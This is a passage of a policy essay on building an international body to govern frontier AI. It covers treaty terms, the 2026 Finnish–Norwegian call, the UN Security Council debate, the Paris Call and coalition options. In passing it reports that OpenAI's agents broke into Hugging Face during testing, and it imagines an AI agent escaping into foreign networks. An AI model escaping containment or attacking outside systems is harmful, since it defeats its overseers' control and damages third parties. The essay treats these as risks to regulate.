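| Montreal Protocol | After 4 years | 1 year | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty's text says three.)

Finke recommends that the limit on computing power last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

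Finke bases the four months on the risk that a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, in which case members would need time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The five-year limit could give too much power to a member that wants fewer restrictions, because if an extension needs everyone's consent, that member can let the treaty expire by refusing. A temporary treaty may still be the only kind that the United States and China would sign, but there is no obvious reason for the duties to test models and report incidents to expire. They could continue under a permanent agreement while the limit on computing power came up for renewal.

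Four months is also too short a notice period for leaving a regulator that controls access to chips. A government could buy as many chips as possible, give notice and be free of inspections before the other members had agreed on a response. A year would be safer, with inspections continuing throughout. Chips that a country bought as a member should stay open to inspection after it leaves. Nuclear suppliers have often attached a similar condition to their exports.

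Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not keep a powerful country compliant for long. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no such clause unless all the other members agree or the treaty implies a right to leave. But a government can stop complying. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without formally withdrawing. A clause requiring a year's notice would at least give the other members some warning.

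The treaty should also set out the remaining members' obligations to one another if a major market leaves. They could keep their testing rules in force but be allowed to continue trading with the departing country for a year without losing their own certificates. That would give them time to negotiate with it before they had to choose between trading with it and keeping their certificates.

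## Do governments want such a body, and could it start without the United States or China?

By early December 2026, leaders of at least 20 countries had asked for talks about an international institution for frontier AI, while the US government had rejected any global regulator. China says it wants global rules, but only ones that states adopt by consensus. No government appears to have published a draft charter.

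### What Finland and Norway asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
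2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

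Only the third request concerns a new body, and it commits nobody to building one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing rules. "Enable verification" could mean inspectors in data centres, or just an agreed way of checking what companies report. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, so he had something ambitious in mind. Some press coverage also went further than the leaders' text. The cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the institution would set "binding" standards, a word the leaders did not use.

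The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined or someone had counted Finland twice.

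The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Most frontier developers are based in those four countries, so most of the signatories were asking for rules that would apply to other countries' companies. That made it easier to sign, though the request isn't unreasonable, since the signatories' residents are exposed to the risks.

### What the powers told the Security Council

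Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. It was the Council's first on the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. That autumn, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

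Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. He wanted governments to share best practices and build their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That is a good argument for testing models, but it doesn't show that each country should have to learn to test them alone.

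The US position had barely changed in a year. At a Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Australian incident happened between the two speeches but did not soften the US position.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance to be formed by consensus as soon as possible. He wanted it to include technical standards and emergency response, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian account of the meeting. He also attacked major powers that form an "us-versus-them clique" in technology.

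Russia's deputy ambassador, by contrast, said that states should decide on their own controls, and that dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and limited to governments (Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

China and Russia therefore sound more favourable to international talks than the United States does, but a system that needs consensus would let either of them block any rule. The need for consensus also lets a government support the talks with little risk that they will produce something it dislikes. Fu did not offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese developers.

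The American companies asked for more than their government did. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted international agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and a way to report serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. The Council heard less from the Chinese industry. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that two Chinese developers would speak, but Shang and Tan's account of the meeting lists four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company.

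#### China's own organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and technical standards. The original proposal did not give the organization the power to inspect Chinese developers.

An offer of access to AI matters to a country with no frontier developer, and the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call promise little such access. But an organisation with its headquarters and main sponsor in China would have the same host-state problem as one based in California. It might also attract states that would otherwise join a stricter body.

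#### The US–China dialogue

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal, which is fair, because it creates no rules for developers and excludes other countries. It could still be useful in an emergency. If an American AI agent escaped into Chinese networks, for example, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. Rivals can evidently agree on something small while they still disagree sharply about inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their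 hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, though the hotline didn't cause the treaty.

### The appeals of October, November and December

In a letter published on 13 October, a group of scientists asked for containment standards and an incident registry, which are both more specific requests than the 22 leaders' call. Containment standards would apply while a company is still testing a model, which is when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. A registry needs no inspectors, and a few governments could start one by themselves, though they would depend on companies to report honestly.

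France then made its own appeal on 9 November, when President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, some by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which governments and developers promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers also promised ways to shut their models down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale cross-border harm. They will also study whether to create an international mechanism for sharing information about incidents.

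Six states signed: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. So did four civil-society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026). Google and Meta are not on the list, and neither are Britain, Japan and the United States, although these three countries took part in the meeting.

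CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The complaint has merit, since the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). The public repository is the most promising part because outsiders will at least be able to see which companies submit results.

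At a UN summit with Barbados, also in November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline.

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted on a draft resolution from Russia. The committee adopts most of its texts without a vote, so the vote shows some disagreement. Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Support for the draft isn't necessarily support for a regulator, because Russia wants controls to remain national.

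The last of these initiatives, the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December, came out of King Charles's efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. The principles do not prescribe regulation.

### Starting with a club led by the United States

The US government has rejected global governance of AI, but it joins smaller arrangements on its own terms. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the technology, energy and transport that advanced AI depends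 on.

The best argument for building a regulator from such a club is that American law controls access to American developers. Britain's AI Security Institute could not test some new models in September because the White House objected, and no treaty among other countries would have changed that. A club that included the United States could also agree quickly on common tests, because its members already share some intelligence and security work. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined, it would cover much of the chip supply chain.

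The main objection is that the club would serve its leader. None of the terms Anews reports from the San Francisco declaration would let the partners examine an American model. The declaration protects the supply chain rather than checking the companies it supplies. China would see the arrangement as the clique Fu complained about and would have little reason to accept its standards.

Supporters could reply that the partners have some influence over the United States, which needs their factories, minerals and money. Kratsios also approves of sharing best practices, and one of the working groups planned under the declaration deals with security. That group could agree on a common way to test models without calling it global governance. A common method would be useful, but the club would become a regulator only if the United States gave foreign testers a right to examine its developers' models.

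### Starting with smaller powers and their markets

A coalition of smaller powers could start without anyone's permission, because each member can decide what companies may sell to its residents. Together, the members are also a large market. The European Union and the other countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call have a combined GDP of roughly $29 trillion, compared with about $31 trillion for the United States, according to IMF estimates for 2025. The EU already has some of the necessary law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

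Such a coalition would probably look more neutral than a body run from Washington or Beijing. It could also expect some cooperation from the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call.

But the GDP figure exaggerates its strength. The Commission president's signature does not commit the EU's 27 members to excluding any model, and several governments have reasons to avoid a quarrel. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco declaration. A government that hopes to buy more American chips may hesitate to bar an American model. In 2025, for example, the other G7 members exempted American companies from their minimum tax rather than face retaliation.

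A developer could also choose to stay out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, blaming unclear regulation. Losing access to a good model can affect security as well as convenience. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A country that had excluded too many models might be short of tools in a similar emergency.

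The coalition can reduce these problems by starting with duties that don't require access to unreleased models. It could require developers to report any incident that affects a member's residents, and to publish evaluation results in a common format. Members could then recognise one another's evaluations, so a company would need to be evaluated only once. A company is unlikely to leave a large market over duties like these, particularly if it has already promised to do most of them.

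AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group in Berlin, thinks governments could go further now. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, criticised the September call, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions, cash.ch reports. His objection to a new institution is also an argument for a coalition that starts by enforcing existing laws. Sharing evidence would help, since a prosecutor in one country often can't find out what a company's agents did in another.

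This approach still wouldn't let the coalition inspect a laboratory in California or Beijing. The coalition could set standards, collect incident reports and test what companies chose to submit, which is less than the IAEA does but more than anyone does internationally for AI now.

#### Britain's G20 plan

Britain wants to build a coalition through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of the presidency. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and said he wanted to advance international standards, according to Libnanews.

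The G20 has the right members, since it includes the United States, China, the EU and several large developing countries. But it decides by consensus, so the United States could stop it from endorsing a regulator. Britain could instead use its G20 presidency to bring willing members together and launch the coalition alongside the summit, not in its final statement. The host also has some control over who attends. Trump, whose country hosts the 2026 summit, said in November 2025 that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited. A coalition meant to last should therefore not depend on the G20 for its membership.

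### Starting with every state, through the UN

A universal body would give a voice to countries that use AI but don't develop it. These countries have a stake in the rules because an escaped AI agent can end up on any country's networks, and they are more likely to resist rules they had no part in writing. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's main advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is that every country takes part on formally equal terms. That forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026.

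The same article concedes that the UN's inclusiveness makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. The first dialogue ended with an 18-page summary by its two chairs, and governments won't try to reach common understandings until the second. At that rate, the UN would take many years to agree on a test for a frontier model.

However, the UN does not always need consensus. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, and a majority can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open talks on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted a treaty the following July. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. An AI treaty made this way could have a council, a secretariat and more than a hundred members but no authority over any leading developer.

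The IAEA's origins suggest a better way to use the UN, which is to have a small group draft the statute and then open it to all countries through the UN. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. Eight countries began drafting its statute, and the group later grew to twelve, including the Soviet Union and India. In October 1956 a conference of 81 states at the UN approved the text, which took effect the following July. Repeating this for AI would be harder because the Trump administration, unlike Eisenhower's, doesn't want such an agency. Finland and Norway could convene the drafters, but they can't offer access to the technology, as the United States did in the 1950s.

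### Do small clubs grow?

Supporters of both kinds of club usually expect other countries to join later. FATF and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates emergency oil stocks, both added members after they were founded.

| | FATF | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1989, by the G7 | 1974, after the Arab oil embargo |
| First members | 15 countries and the European Commission | 16 countries, with Norway taking part under a special agreement |
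| Later membership | 28 by 1992 and 40 by 2023 | More than 30 |
| Prominent latecomer | Russia, which joined in 2003 | France, which joined in 1992 |
| China | Member since 2007 | Associate since 2015, without a vote |
| Main condition of entry | An evaluation of the country's laws and their enforcement | Membership of the OECD, and oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports |

FATF grew faster because criminals could move money to any country outside it, which gave members a reason to bring in more financial centres. Regional bodies have extended its reach by committing more than 200 jurisdictions to its recommendations, though most of those jurisdictions have no vote in FATF itself.

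The International Energy Agency (IEA) has been held back by its rule that only OECD members can become full members. The rule made sense in 1974, when the OECD included most large oil importers, but it now excludes China, the world's largest importer, from full membership. An AI body should therefore set its own entry conditions, such as having a law on frontier AI and a regulator to enforce it, rather than require membership of another organisation.

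The United States helped found both clubs, so neither case shows that one can start without it. China was in neither at the start and joined FATF 18 years later. This gives some support for starting without China, but AI is a harder case because China is a leading AI developer now, whereas it was not a leading financial centre when FATF began in 1989.

Treaties that started without either power have a mixed record. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, took effect in 2002 and has more than 120 members, but the United States, China and Russia are not among them. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did better for a long time. More than 160 states joined, and for years the United States largely avoided using the mines, though it never joined.

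Then, in the winter of 2025–26, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because Russia had never joined and they feared an attack. Members of an AI coalition might likewise accept limits on AI while they felt safe, and abandon them once a rival outside the agreement looked dangerous. Duties to report incidents and test products would probably survive such pressure better than limits on development, because a member would give up little by keeping those duties in a crisis.

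### Where governments could take a decision

Several meetings are already on the calendar, but few of them can create anything.

| When | Meeting | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, chaired by the United States | Leaders could endorse talks by consensus, which is very unlikely under an American chair |
| December 2026 | General Assembly votes on its committees' drafts | A majority can adopt or reject what the Second Committee sends it, but the resolutions don't bind states |
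| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York | Governments can record common understandings, but not adopt binding rules |
| During 2027 | Meetings of the G20 under Britain | All members could agree on standards, or a willing group could announce its own body |
| From September 2027 | Next session of the General Assembly | A majority can call a treaty conference or set up a body that advises states |

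Switzerland also plans to host the next international AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. These summits usually end in a voluntary declaration, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris in February 2025.

The May meeting is important despite its limited powers because it is the last scheduled occasion for all governments to discuss AI together before the General Assembly's autumn session. If a group of states wants the Assembly to call a treaty conference that autumn, it should have a draft ready by the May meeting. The conference would have almost no time to negotiate before the Secretary-General's deadline in November 2027.

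A coalition could act without waiting for any of these meetings. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both the September call and the Paris Call, and they could set up a shared incident registry through an exchange of letters.
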